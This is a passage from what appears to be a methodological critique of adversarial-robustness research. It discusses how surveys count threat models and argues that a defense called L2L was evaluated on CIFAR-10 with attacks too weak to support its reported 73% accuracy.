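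A survey would count this paper as reporting a threat model if its coders only check for an entry, but not if they look for the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget in that entry. A stricter method would be to ask two coders to write down these three things from the paper alone and then compare their notes. If the notes differ, the claim is too vague to test. This takes much longer than checking for an entry, which may be one reason surveys of hundreds of papers tend to count things that are easier to spot.

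The entry on adaptive attacks has a similar weakness. It lists two standard attacks and the network that L2L trains to produce adversarial examples. This last attack is specific to the defense, but not necessarily strong.

The results suggest that the attacks were too weak for at least one version of the defense. When the developers combined L2L with another training method, they reported 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack in their table, apparently at the usual budget of 0.031. The most robust model on the corresponding RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 had less than 67%. L2L may have been unusually good, but a stronger attack would probably have lowered the 73%. In the same table, accuracy with the other training method alone fell from 75% to 62% when the developers switched to a different attack and ran it for longer.
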